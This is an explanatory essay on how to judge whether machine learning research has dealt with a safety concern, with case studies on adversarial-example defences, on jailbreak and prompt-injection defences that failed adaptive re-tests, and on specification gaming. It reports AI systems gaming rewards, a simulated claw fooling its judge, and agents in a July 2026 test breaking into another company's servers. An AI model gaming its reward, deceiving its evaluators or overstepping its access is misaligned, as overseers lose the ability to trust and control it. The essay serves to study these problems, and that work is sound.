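# How to judge whether mainstream machine learning has already addressed a safety concern

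## What it means for a field to have addressed a safety concern

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Such programs now read medical scans, drive cars and answer questions from the public, and people inside and outside the field keep raising safety concerns about them. A common reply is that researchers already know about the problem and are dealing with it. Sometimes that is true. Anyone deciding whether to pursue a concern or drop it has reason to ask how often it is true, and exactly what it means when it is.

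"Mainstream machine learning" here means the research that large conferences and laboratories publish, together with the tools and habits that most practitioners share. A "failure mode" is a specific way a system goes wrong under conditions that someone can state, such as a car misreading a stop sign when snow covers half of it. "Self-driving cars are unsafe" is too general to count as a failure mode, because nobody could check whether a field had dealt with it.

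Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took an optimistic view in early 2020 in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Shah expected researchers to see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build an AI system with the wrong aims. Shah thought the likely point of disagreement with pessimists was whether the field would really solve the problems or would apply "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale". A reader sided with the pessimists, saying that machine learning has a strong culture of applying "random fixes until something looks like it works". Shah agreed that researchers often do this, but only where the results don't immediately matter, and asked for examples of such fixes doing real damage.

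Shah also wrote that nobody thinks researchers have solved bias, and that people deploy biased systems anyway because the benefit of using them is larger than the harm. The field is working on bias, but users of those systems still run into it.

People inside the field rely on the reply too. In *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023), a machine learning researcher describes knowing the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but assuming that colleagues "must have good reasons not to be worried". After ten years in the field, the researcher believed that the main reasons were cultural and historical. One person's testimony can't establish how common this mistake is, but it does show that researchers can be unworried without having an answer to the arguments.

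### Five stages

"The field is dealing with it" can mean any of five things:

- Noticed: someone has described the failure mode clearly enough for others to recognise it.
- Measured: someone has counted how often it happens, or built a test that shows how badly a system suffers from it.
- Fix proposed: someone has published a method that is supposed to remove or reduce it.
- Fix independently tested: people other than the inventors have tried the method and reported how well it works.
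- Fix in routine use: the systems that people actually meet include the fix as a matter of course.

Progress on a concern can stop at any of these stages. The delay for a later stage is the time from the first clear report of the failure mode to that stage.

Reversing cars are a good example because the dates are on record, most of them in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), a rule from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. A driver backing out of a driveway cannot see a small child directly behind the car. In February 2008 Congress ordered the regulator to do something about it. Ordinary crash databases miss most of these accidents because they happen off public roads, so measuring the problem required a special count. With that count included, the regulator estimated that reversing cars and light trucks killed about 210 people a year, 82 of them children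 under five.

In December 2010 NHTSA proposed that every driver should be able to see a zone of 10 by 20 feet behind the vehicle. It considered mirrors, sensors and cameras, and the cheaper options did badly in tests. Drivers with sensors mostly ignored the warning, or paused briefly and kept reversing. Extra mirrors gave an image too small and distorted to help. Cameras did better, though NHTSA estimated that they were only 28 to 33 percent effective.

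The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, ran an outside test. Its *Rearview cameras reduce police-reported backing crashes* (2016) found that, across 22 states, cars with optional cameras had 16 percent fewer backing crashes than the same models without them. Most of those crashes involved one car backing into another, so the result is only indirect evidence about children in driveways.

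Reversing cameras became compulsory on all new cars in May 2018. At one trauma centre, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2025), cases of small children hit by reversing vehicles fell from about 7.2 a year before that date to 2.7 a year after it. The drop is large, although a before-and-after comparison at a single hospital can't separate the rule's effect from other changes, and many carmakers were fitting cameras before they had to.

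It took under three years from the Act of 2008 to get a proposed fix, and ten years to get a camera in every new car. The regulator expected the old vehicles to last until roughly 2054, so it will take about 46 years to get a camera in nearly every car on the road. These figures all understate the delay, because someone must have reported the problem before Congress legislated. The stages also overlapped, since carmakers were already selling cameras as options when the insurers' institute tested them. Someone who said in 2012 that the regulator was working on the problem would have been right, but carmakers could still build new cars without cameras for another six years.

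The best-documented argument that mainstream machine learning already addresses AI safety is a literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025). They started from almost 2,800 candidate papers, kept 383 whose stated motivation included making AI safe, and sorted them by type of risk. They found "a vast array of concrete safety work". The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with what they call undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction or tamper with their own reward.

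Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is strong evidence that researchers have noticed many failure modes, measured a good number of them and proposed fixes. It is much weaker evidence that the fixes have been independently tested or put into use. A paper that introduces a method usually contains its inventors' own tests, and a count of papers doesn't show whether anyone uses the method. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that real-world testing of robots and other physical systems remains fairly limited. Their search also stopped in November 2023 and covered mainly peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out much of what AI companies have done.

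Researchers have also published lists of problems they know about and have not fixed. One is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, who worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, all firmly in the mainstream of the field. They reported that defences against malicious inputs were struggling to keep pace with attacks. They also doubted that testing by experts is enough without the passage of time, citing Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map, which passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

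### How machine learning research works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training means changing those numbers step by step so that the model makes fewer errors on a collection of examples, the training data. A model can achieve this by memorising the examples, which is useless in practice, so researchers hold some examples back as a test set. If the model gets *k* of *n* test examples wrong, *k*/*n* estimates how often it will be wrong on new ones.

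The estimate is good only under three conditions. First, the new examples must come from the same source as the test examples. When they don't, there is a distribution shift, and the error rate can be far higher. Second, there must be nobody choosing inputs to fool the model, as an attacker does with an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Third, the test set must not have been used to train or select the model. This condition fails if the training data contains test questions or answers, which is called contamination, or if someone picks the best of a thousand models by their scores on the same test set.

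Some systems learn from a reward instead of from labelled examples. The system acts, a scoring program or a human rater gives the action a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Chatbot developers commonly use both methods, training first on a large amount of text and then on rewards. Training on rewards also reinforces ways of getting a high score that the designer never intended, which researchers call specification gaming.

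A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems, and a leaderboard ranks systems by their scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, meaning that researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the standard worry that researchers may gradually build models that exploit quirks of the test data, so that scores misrepresent what the models can do. Competition organisers can partly address this by deciding the final ranking with a separate test set that is used only once. The website Kaggle does this, while showing entrants a public ranking throughout the contest (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019).

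The choice of score also affects which failures researchers notice. The reader who challenged Shah gave image generation as an example. Until about 2014, researchers mostly graded image models by likelihood, which is roughly how probable a model makes real pictures. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones, then produced excellent-looking pictures, but they had poor likelihood scores and left out whole classes of image. Researchers moved to new scores that rated picture quality and, according to the reader, patched the omissions without ever really solving them. Shah replied that people probably wanted a few good-looking pictures more than variety, which would make the choice sensible. Both could be right. A failure that doesn't lower anyone's score can persist for a long time without anyone having decided that it is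 harmless.

Conferences also do some of the selecting, because machine learning researchers publish mostly at large yearly meetings where reviewers accept or reject each paper. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that these meetings sometimes accept and even highlight flawed work, and have no official process for correcting it afterwards. If that is right, a new method with a better score is easier to publish than evidence that last year's method does not work. Many concerns would then probably get as far as a proposed fix and no further.

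### Three quantities, and why lists of oversights do not supply them

To judge the reply in general, we need to know how often a field misses a failure mode, how long the gap lasts, and how often a concern proves unfounded or much smaller than claimed. Knowing only one of these can mislead badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 concerns are false alarms and the field deals with 30 of the other 40 in good time. The field has missed a quarter of the real problems, but an outsider who picks one of the 100 concerns at random has only a one in ten chance of finding a problem that is real and neglected. The value of finding one depends on the delay, since the outsider adds little if the field would deal with the problem by itself within a few months.

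We can't estimate the first quantity by collecting famous oversights. If a field handled *H* failure modes in good time, missed *K* that have since come to light, and missed *U* that nobody has discovered yet, the share it missed is (*K* + *U*) / (*H* + *K* + *U*). A list of famous oversights contains only some of *K*. Twenty known oversights are compatible with a miss rate of 1 percent, if the field handled 1,980 other problems and nothing remains hidden, or 80 percent, if it handled 20 and another 60 remain undiscovered. Making the list longer doesn't help, because it would still leave out *H* and *U*.

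Estimates of how long oversights typically last are also biased. Some oversights become famous because they lasted so long, which makes the typical duration look longer than it is. Oversights that haven't been corrected yet have no end date, and leaving them out makes it look shorter. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Collections of false alarms have the same problem. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume of case studies on early warnings covered only warnings that authorities had failed to act on. Its editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. For a later volume, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 alleged false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and found that only four qualified, including the mass vaccination against swine flu that the United States began in 1976. About a third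 of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and for another third the evidence was inconclusive.

Four out of 88 is not a rate of false alarms, because the 88 were accusations of overreaction, most of them from a handful of authors, rather than a sample of all alarms. The definition also lowered the count. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a regulator had acted on the alarm, which excluded the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and on the plainer definition used here it is about as clear a false alarm as there could be. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. That may be true, but two collections assembled under different rules can't establish it.

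Other kinds of evidence are better for answering particular questions. Repeated tests of a claimed fix are the most direct check on whether it holds, but only for failure modes that attracted determined testers. Incident reports prove that a failure reaches real users but are almost no help in estimating how often. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns that many events are never reported to its voluntary reporting system and most reports are not investigated, so the reports are good for identifying hazards but generally unsuitable for working out distributions or trends.

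Audits of benchmarks and published papers can yield a true percentage if the auditors chose their sample by a rule and not because something looked wrong. However, it is a percentage of papers or test questions, not of safety concerns. Head counts show how many people work on a problem, and surveys show what researchers believe about it, but neither shows whether the fixes work. Older fields such as medicine and aviation have records long enough to cover delays from beginning to end, though they differ from machine learning in their regulators, pace and products. Cases in which machine learning did deal with a concern help to fill in *H*, which lists of oversights omit, but a search for successes is as selective as a search for failures.

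## Adversarial examples: twenty years of tested defences

Outsiders have probably tested claimed fixes for adversarial examples more thoroughly than those for any other failure mode in machine learning. The test checks whether a model still gets an input right after an attacker has changed it within a fixed limit. Researchers have worked on the problem since at least 2004. Between 2017 and 2025, four large re-tests covered 44 published defences, and two of the 44 survived.

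### Spam, malware and then images

An early spam filter gave each word a weight according to how typical it was of spam, and blocked a message if its total weight was too high. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, reported that spammers soon learned to get past such filters by adding innocent words, and that each repair to the filter led to new tricks. They proposed treating filtering as a game. The spammer makes the changes that get a message through with the least effort, or gives up if they would take more effort than the message is worth. A designer who can work out those changes in advance can build a filter that catches the disguised message too. In their experiments, such a filter sometimes did far better than an ordinary one.

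That game assumed that each side knew everything about the other. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They proved that, against a filter that adds up word weights, the spammer can find a disguise with at most twice as many word changes as the best possible one. The number of tests needed grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of words the filter tracks, so keeping such a filter secret was not much of a defence.

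Many researchers then hoped that more complicated models would be safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its contributors, describes how that hope ended. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack worked for only 0.025 percent of the malicious files, and they concluded that the detector was protected by its nonlinearity, meaning that it did more than add up weighted features. But they had used an attack suited to linear models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which Šrndić and Laskov co-authored, overturned their conclusion the same year. It introduced an attack designed for nonlinear models and showed that such PDF detectors, including those based on neural networks, were easy to evade.

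In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the same failure, which they found while trying to understand what image-recognition networks respond to. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli they had expected obvious changes to the object or its background. They found such a change for every picture they tried in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still left about half correctly classified, while targeted changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The same altered pictures often fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

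Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples", and much research followed. Biggio and Roli complain that much of it dated the subject from 2014 and rediscovered attacks and weaknesses that security researchers already knew about. They are claiming credit for their own community, but the dates support them. A leading machine learning conference held a workshop on attacks against learning systems in 2007. Someone who asked in 2012 whether the field knew that attackers could fool its models would have got different answers from different researchers. People working on spam and malware knew, but most of the people building image recognisers, whose methods the rest of the field was about to adopt, apparently did not.

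### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". An attacker who wants a cat picture to come out as "dog" lowers every input that has a positive weight by a small amount *e*, and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score in the same direction, so the changes add up:

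fall in score = *e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

If the average absolute weight is *m*, the score falls by *e* × *n* × *m*. No input changes by more than *e*, but the fall is proportional to the number of inputs.

In CIFAR-10, for example, a standard collection of small photographs, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. If these numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker might be allowed to change each by at most 8/255 (about 0.0314), which is eight steps on the 256-level scale that ordinary image files use. If the average absolute weight is 0.05 (an invented figure), the attacker can lower the score by 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.05, or about 4.8. A score of 2, which the usual formula converts to 88 percent confidence in "cat", would fall to −2.8, or 6 percent.

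Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. They would typically move the score by only about 0.09, because their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That is why a model can cope with a lot of noise and still fail against a much smaller change that somebody has chosen. The number of inputs matters too. With 100 inputs and the same average weight, the attacker could lower the score by only 0.16, and the model would still answer "cat". (The effect grows with the number of inputs only if the weights don't shrink just as fast.)

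Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial examples on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the full range, which leaves the digits legible to people, raised the model's error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. The same method made a neural network trained to recognise all ten digits misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images.

The account is exact for linear models but doubtful for deep networks. It assumes that a network behaves like a linear model near any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption, and the experiments contradicted it. The original and altered inputs typically lay in regions where the network followed different linear rules, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived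 from the assumption works anyway. Researchers therefore had a reliable way to produce the failure but no agreed explanation for it, which made it hard to know in advance whether a proposed fix would address the cause.

### Training against the worst case

The most durable defence is adversarial training, which means altering inputs to fool the model during training and teaching it the right answers for them. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their digit recogniser, its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size made almost no difference, as the arithmetic predicts. But they used a quick, one-step attack, and a model trained to resist a weak attack can still fail against a stronger one.

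Aleksander Mądry and colleagues put the method on a firmer footing in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wrote the goal as a problem with a maximisation inside a minimisation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *d* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *d*, *y*) ], with every entry of *d* between −*e* and *e*

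Here *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *d* for the attacker's change. *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The inner step finds the permitted change to a picture that most increases the current model's loss. The outer step then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the changed picture. Training repeats both steps for many pictures, finding new changes each time, because the worst change for an earlier version of the model may be harmless to the current one.

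The formula also shows the method's weaknesses. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates the solution with a series of small steps and might miss the worst change. The model learns to resist only changes within the chosen limit. Each round of training also requires a new attack on every picture, which takes a lot of computation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which includes a survey of defences, still reports that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, doesn't carry over to kinds of attack that the training left out, and tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

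### Three re-tests of image defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it with standard attacks. In an adaptive test, which is stricter, someone who knows how the defence works tries to defeat it. This is fair because a real attacker can also study the defence and needs only one attack that works.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, from the first seven papers to propose any. Researchers had turned to detection because attempts to make models classify altered images correctly had gone badly. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker who did know, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

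One of their results shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. A detector for altered handwritten digits caught 98.5 percent of the adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than they would have been without the detector. A reader who saw only the first number would have thought the problem nearly solved.

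The next re-test, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It covered those that claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model, except for two that came with mathematical proofs. Of the nine that remained, six failed completely, one failed partly and two held.

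Seven of the nine defences had the same weakness. Attack programs usually look for a harmful change to the input by following the gradient, the direction of change that increases the model's error fastest. These seven defences made the gradient useless for this search, sometimes unintentionally. Harmful changes still existed, but the standard test no longer found them.

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that a defence's inventor could have checked for. An attacker who can change a picture without limit can always produce an error, for example, so if the model's accuracy stays above zero under such an attack, the search for errors isn't working. Random guessing also should not find errors that a directed search has missed. These checks take little effort, and Mądry's group had run all of them on adversarial training.

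The two defences that held were adversarial training and a closely related method. Both models still got most images wrong under attack. The first classified 47 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and the second classified 15 percent correctly at about half that limit.

After this, more inventors began to test their own defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences whose inventors had tried to do this. All thirteen failed. No single line of attack would have worked against all of them, and the paper's main conclusion is that a person has to tailor an adaptive test to each defence, which makes it harder to replace such testing with a standard program. The inventors were already attempting adaptive tests, which suggests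 that their main problem wasn't ignorance of the right standard. It may have been that someone who has spent months building a defence is not the best person to break it.

### Robust accuracy on one small problem

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within a stated limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records it for dozens of published methods. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 entries at a limit of 8/255.

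| Method | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| A method with partial mathematical proof (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Leading entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Four other methods (2019 and 2020) | 89.16% to 93.79% | 0.00% to 1.35% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points in six years, and the leading method is only about one point less accurate on unaltered pictures than an undefended model. That method needed a very large network and 300 million artificial pictures, 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. It still misclassifies about 26% of pictures under attack, compared with 6% without an attack.

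The four methods in the bottom row are published defences, two of them from major conferences, that turned out to give essentially no protection. Other entries have lost part of their original score. One 2021 method scored 71.28 percent under the leaderboard's standard automated attack, but only 64.20 percent once someone had added a further attack. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how robust a model is, because a better attack can only lower it. The 2020 method with a proof is an exception, because its proof guarantees that no change within the limit will cause an error on 32.24 percent of pictures. However, the model classifies fewer than half of the unaltered pictures correctly, so it is of little practical use.

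The leading entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The methods may be approaching a limit, or researchers may have lost interest in small photographs once language models became the main subject. The leaderboard isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Adversarial examples also show that the number of papers on a problem is a poor guide to whether it has been solved. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples in the two years up to late 2017. At that pace there would be more than 800 by now, but the pace very likely rose, and a total in the thousands seems plausible. Anyone who took the size of this literature as a sign that the field had the problem under control would have been wrong for the whole period. A large literature may even be a sign that a problem is still open, since researchers have less reason to publish another method when an existing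 one works.

Researchers had noticed the failure and proposed a fix by 2004, but no fix survived a re-test of this kind until 2018. Twenty-two years after the first report, there was still no adequate fix for routine use. As of May 2026, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, no defence was at once practical for large models, backed by proof, and robust to the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

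### The same mistake with language models

Language models brought two new versions of the problem. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce material that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of the user's. Prompt injection matters more as people let these systems act for them, because a system with access to someone's email and files can be made to send the wrong email or delete the wrong file.

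Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences against these attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences included warnings or reminders added to the model's instructions, training on known attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks on the model's behaviour. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the re-test, attacks got past all twelve defences, with success rates above 90 percent for most of them.

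One defence, MetaSecAlign, let through 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks but 96 percent in the adaptive test. The lowest rates in the adaptive test were 71 percent for a filter called PIGuard and 76 percent for MELON. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about one of its checks, and its rate rose to 95 percent when the attacker knew its design. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69 percent of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

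The original results had looked so good because the inventors had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that they hadn't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues judge that adaptive testing of language model defences is in a worse state than the testing of image defences was ten years earlier. Researchers who moved on to language models largely did without the knowledge already published in well-known papers from the same conferences. Biggio and Roli had made the same complaint about the deep learning researchers of 2014.

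Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether a defence could be beaten at all, so their percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use. They mostly tested the defences one at a time. They also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

More recently, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) got similar results with much less effort. The study tested web agents, which click and type on websites for a user. Some see only a picture of the screen, and others also get a list of the page's buttons and other elements. The researchers built 360 attack pages based on ten real websites and ran them locally, with harmless files and invented passwords. The attacker knew how each defence worked but could not inspect its internals, and had at most ten rounds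 to improve an attack.

The average success rate was 91.87 percent across ten defence set-ups for the first type of agent, and 91.99 percent across eleven for the second. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as requesting a malicious file, before any alarm went off. The scoring favoured the attacker in one way, because an attack counted if the agent typed anything into a fake sign-in page, even if it wasn't the user's password. Since these are averages, one defence may also have done much better than the rest. Still, if ten rounds are enough to get past most of these defences, unrealistic attacker resources can't explain their weakness.

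The four re-tests of 2017 to 2025 don't give a simple failure rate for defences in general. The 2017 and 2018 teams chose their samples by a rule. In 2017 it was the first seven papers on detection, and in 2018 it was the relevant papers from one conference. Two of those 19 defences held. The 2020 and 2025 teams picked defences to cover a variety of techniques, so their 25 failures out of 25 may not be representative. Publication may also be biased, because a failed attempt to break a defence makes a less interesting paper. RobustBench is a useful check on this, since it includes many defences that have kept most of their original score. Nearly all of its top entries use some form of adversarial training.

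Nicholas Carlini is also an author of all four re-tests. That is not a reason to doubt the results, since the 2017 and 2018 teams published their code and researchers at other institutions have continued to break defences. But it does show how few people can end up doing the work of the fourth stage. Hundreds of people were proposing fixes and conference reviewers were accepting them, while much of what the field learned about whether the fixes worked came from a handful of people who chose to check.

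### The argument that there is no progress

Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote a much more pessimistic position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML. It argues that the move to language models has made the problem harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warns that another decade of work may produce little.

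Their argument centres on the contrast with images. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes no pixel by more than 8/255 and the label is wrong, and a computer can check both conditions. With a chatbot, somebody has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often leave this to a second language model, which makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. The attacker also has no natural limit and can write anything, at any length, over as many turns as the conversation allows.

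Adversarial training, the one defence that worked for images, is weaker for text because it depends on finding the most damaging input, and automated search is much less reliable for text than for pixels. People still find many of the best attacks by hand, as the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran suggests. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so an outsider who repeats a test may be testing a different system.

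Prompt injection is a partial exception to the first difficulty, because it is usually clear whether an agent sent an email it shouldn't have. But Rando and colleagues point out that a proper test needs a realistic environment with working tools, which is expensive to build, so researchers often simulate one and let a language model judge the outcome. The web agent study instead judges outcomes using page addresses, recorded actions and server logs. This better measurement has made the poor state of the defences easier to see.

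Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the work looks harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. This is probably true, but it explains slow progress without showing that there has been any. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because some material is never acceptable, whereas "cat" is the right answer for some pictures. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that methods for spotting it inside the model resemble the image detectors that failed in 2017.

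The other two views are stronger. Newer models do seem to be harder to attack than older ones, and companies add several layers of safeguards. Rando and colleagues accept that typical attacks may now succeed less often, and that layered safeguards have clearly protected users. But they deny that there has been much improvement in the worst case, where a determined attacker looks for the one input that works. This claim is narrower than the paper's title and much better supported.

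The importance of the distinction depends on how much harm a single failure does and how often an attacker can try. Spam filters have never been secure in the worst case, but email is still usable because one unwanted message does little harm. In a made-up example where each attempt to trick an agent has a 1 percent chance of success, most users will never notice a problem. But an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one success may do serious harm if the agent has access to a company's files.

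Three safeguards that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes were independent. But an attacker who adapts to all three looks for inputs on which they fail together, so multiplying their failure rates doesn't give the failure rate of the whole system. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks. Some layered systems may be stronger, since companies can also limit the number of attempts, ban accounts and restrict what an agent may do without asking.

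Rando and colleagues object to layered safeguards mainly because these safeguards make systems harder for outsiders to study. Some of the protection comes from attackers not knowing how the system works, and independent researchers don't know either. A safeguard can then go into routine use, and do some good, even though no outsider has given it the kind of test that 42 of the 44 published defences failed.

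## Specification gaming: from case reports to incidents in deployed systems

Unlike adversarial examples, specification gaming doesn't need an attacker, because ordinary training on rewards can teach a system to get a high score by an unintended route. Researchers published a clear case in 1998 and a partial fix, with a proof, in 1999. Before 2025, they mostly did not measure how often language models game their specifications. In July 2026, AI agents that were taking a test broke into another company's servers while looking for a way to pass it.

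### From a circling bicycle to a general problem

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning, or training on rewards, to teach a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. A beginner almost never reaches such a goal by luck, so they added small rewards for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm treated this as a mistake in their reward and corrected it, which was reasonable, since they wanted to know how a program could learn to ride.

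In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described such mistakes as one general problem and made it one of five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so might stop looking. They argued that cases in so many different areas suggested a deep problem, and expected it to become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

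OpenAI published the best-known case that December. In the video game CoastRunners, people try to win a boat race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

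Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind started a public list of specification gaming cases in 2018. The list had about 60 entries by 2020, when DeepMind published an article about such cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of dangers from AI, retells some of the article's examples in its review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). In one, a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball hovered between the ball and the camera, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded. In another, a simulated body exploited a bug in the simulated physics to slide along the ground instead of walking.

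Many researchers were still treating their own cases as nuisances or funny stories. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected dozens of cases from people who breed programs by simulated evolution. They complained that researchers usually saw such behaviour as an obstacle to get past and rarely as a result worth publishing. So people in the field, including staff at two leading laboratories, did know about specification gaming in 2018, but they mainly had a list of stories.

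### Why optimisation finds the gap

A designer may reward a proxy for the intended outcome because the proxy is easier to measure or quicker to learn from. For example, the designer may reward progress towards a goal instead of arrival at it. The designer chooses the proxy because it usually goes together with the intended outcome. But training selects the behaviour with the highest reward, so it can favour unusual behaviour that scores well on the proxy without achieving that outcome.

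Suppose that honest ways of doing a task earn up to 80 points, while one possible method in every thousand exploits a flaw in the reward, earning 100 points and achieving nothing. A training process that tries ten methods has a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw, while one that tries 5,000 has a 99 percent chance and will favour the exploit once it finds it. A designer who checks the reward on a weak system can therefore learn very little about how a stronger system will behave under the same reward.

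Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large scoring model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller scoring models to imitate it. Then they had a language model write many answers to each question and kept the one that a small scoring model liked best. The large model's score for the chosen answers followed this curve:

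true score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the scoring model. The true score rises until *d* reaches *a*/(2*b*) and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. The proxy is useful up to that point, so a designer can't avoid the problem just by refusing to use one.

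### A fix with a proof, for part of the problem

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to add helpful rewards without causing the problem in the bicycle example. Their paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, discusses that example and a simulated football player that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate beside it.

Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, which might be a rough guess at how close the state is to the goal. When the system moves from one state to the next, it gets an added reward of

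*F* = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, one that arrives two steps later counts γ² times as much, and so on.

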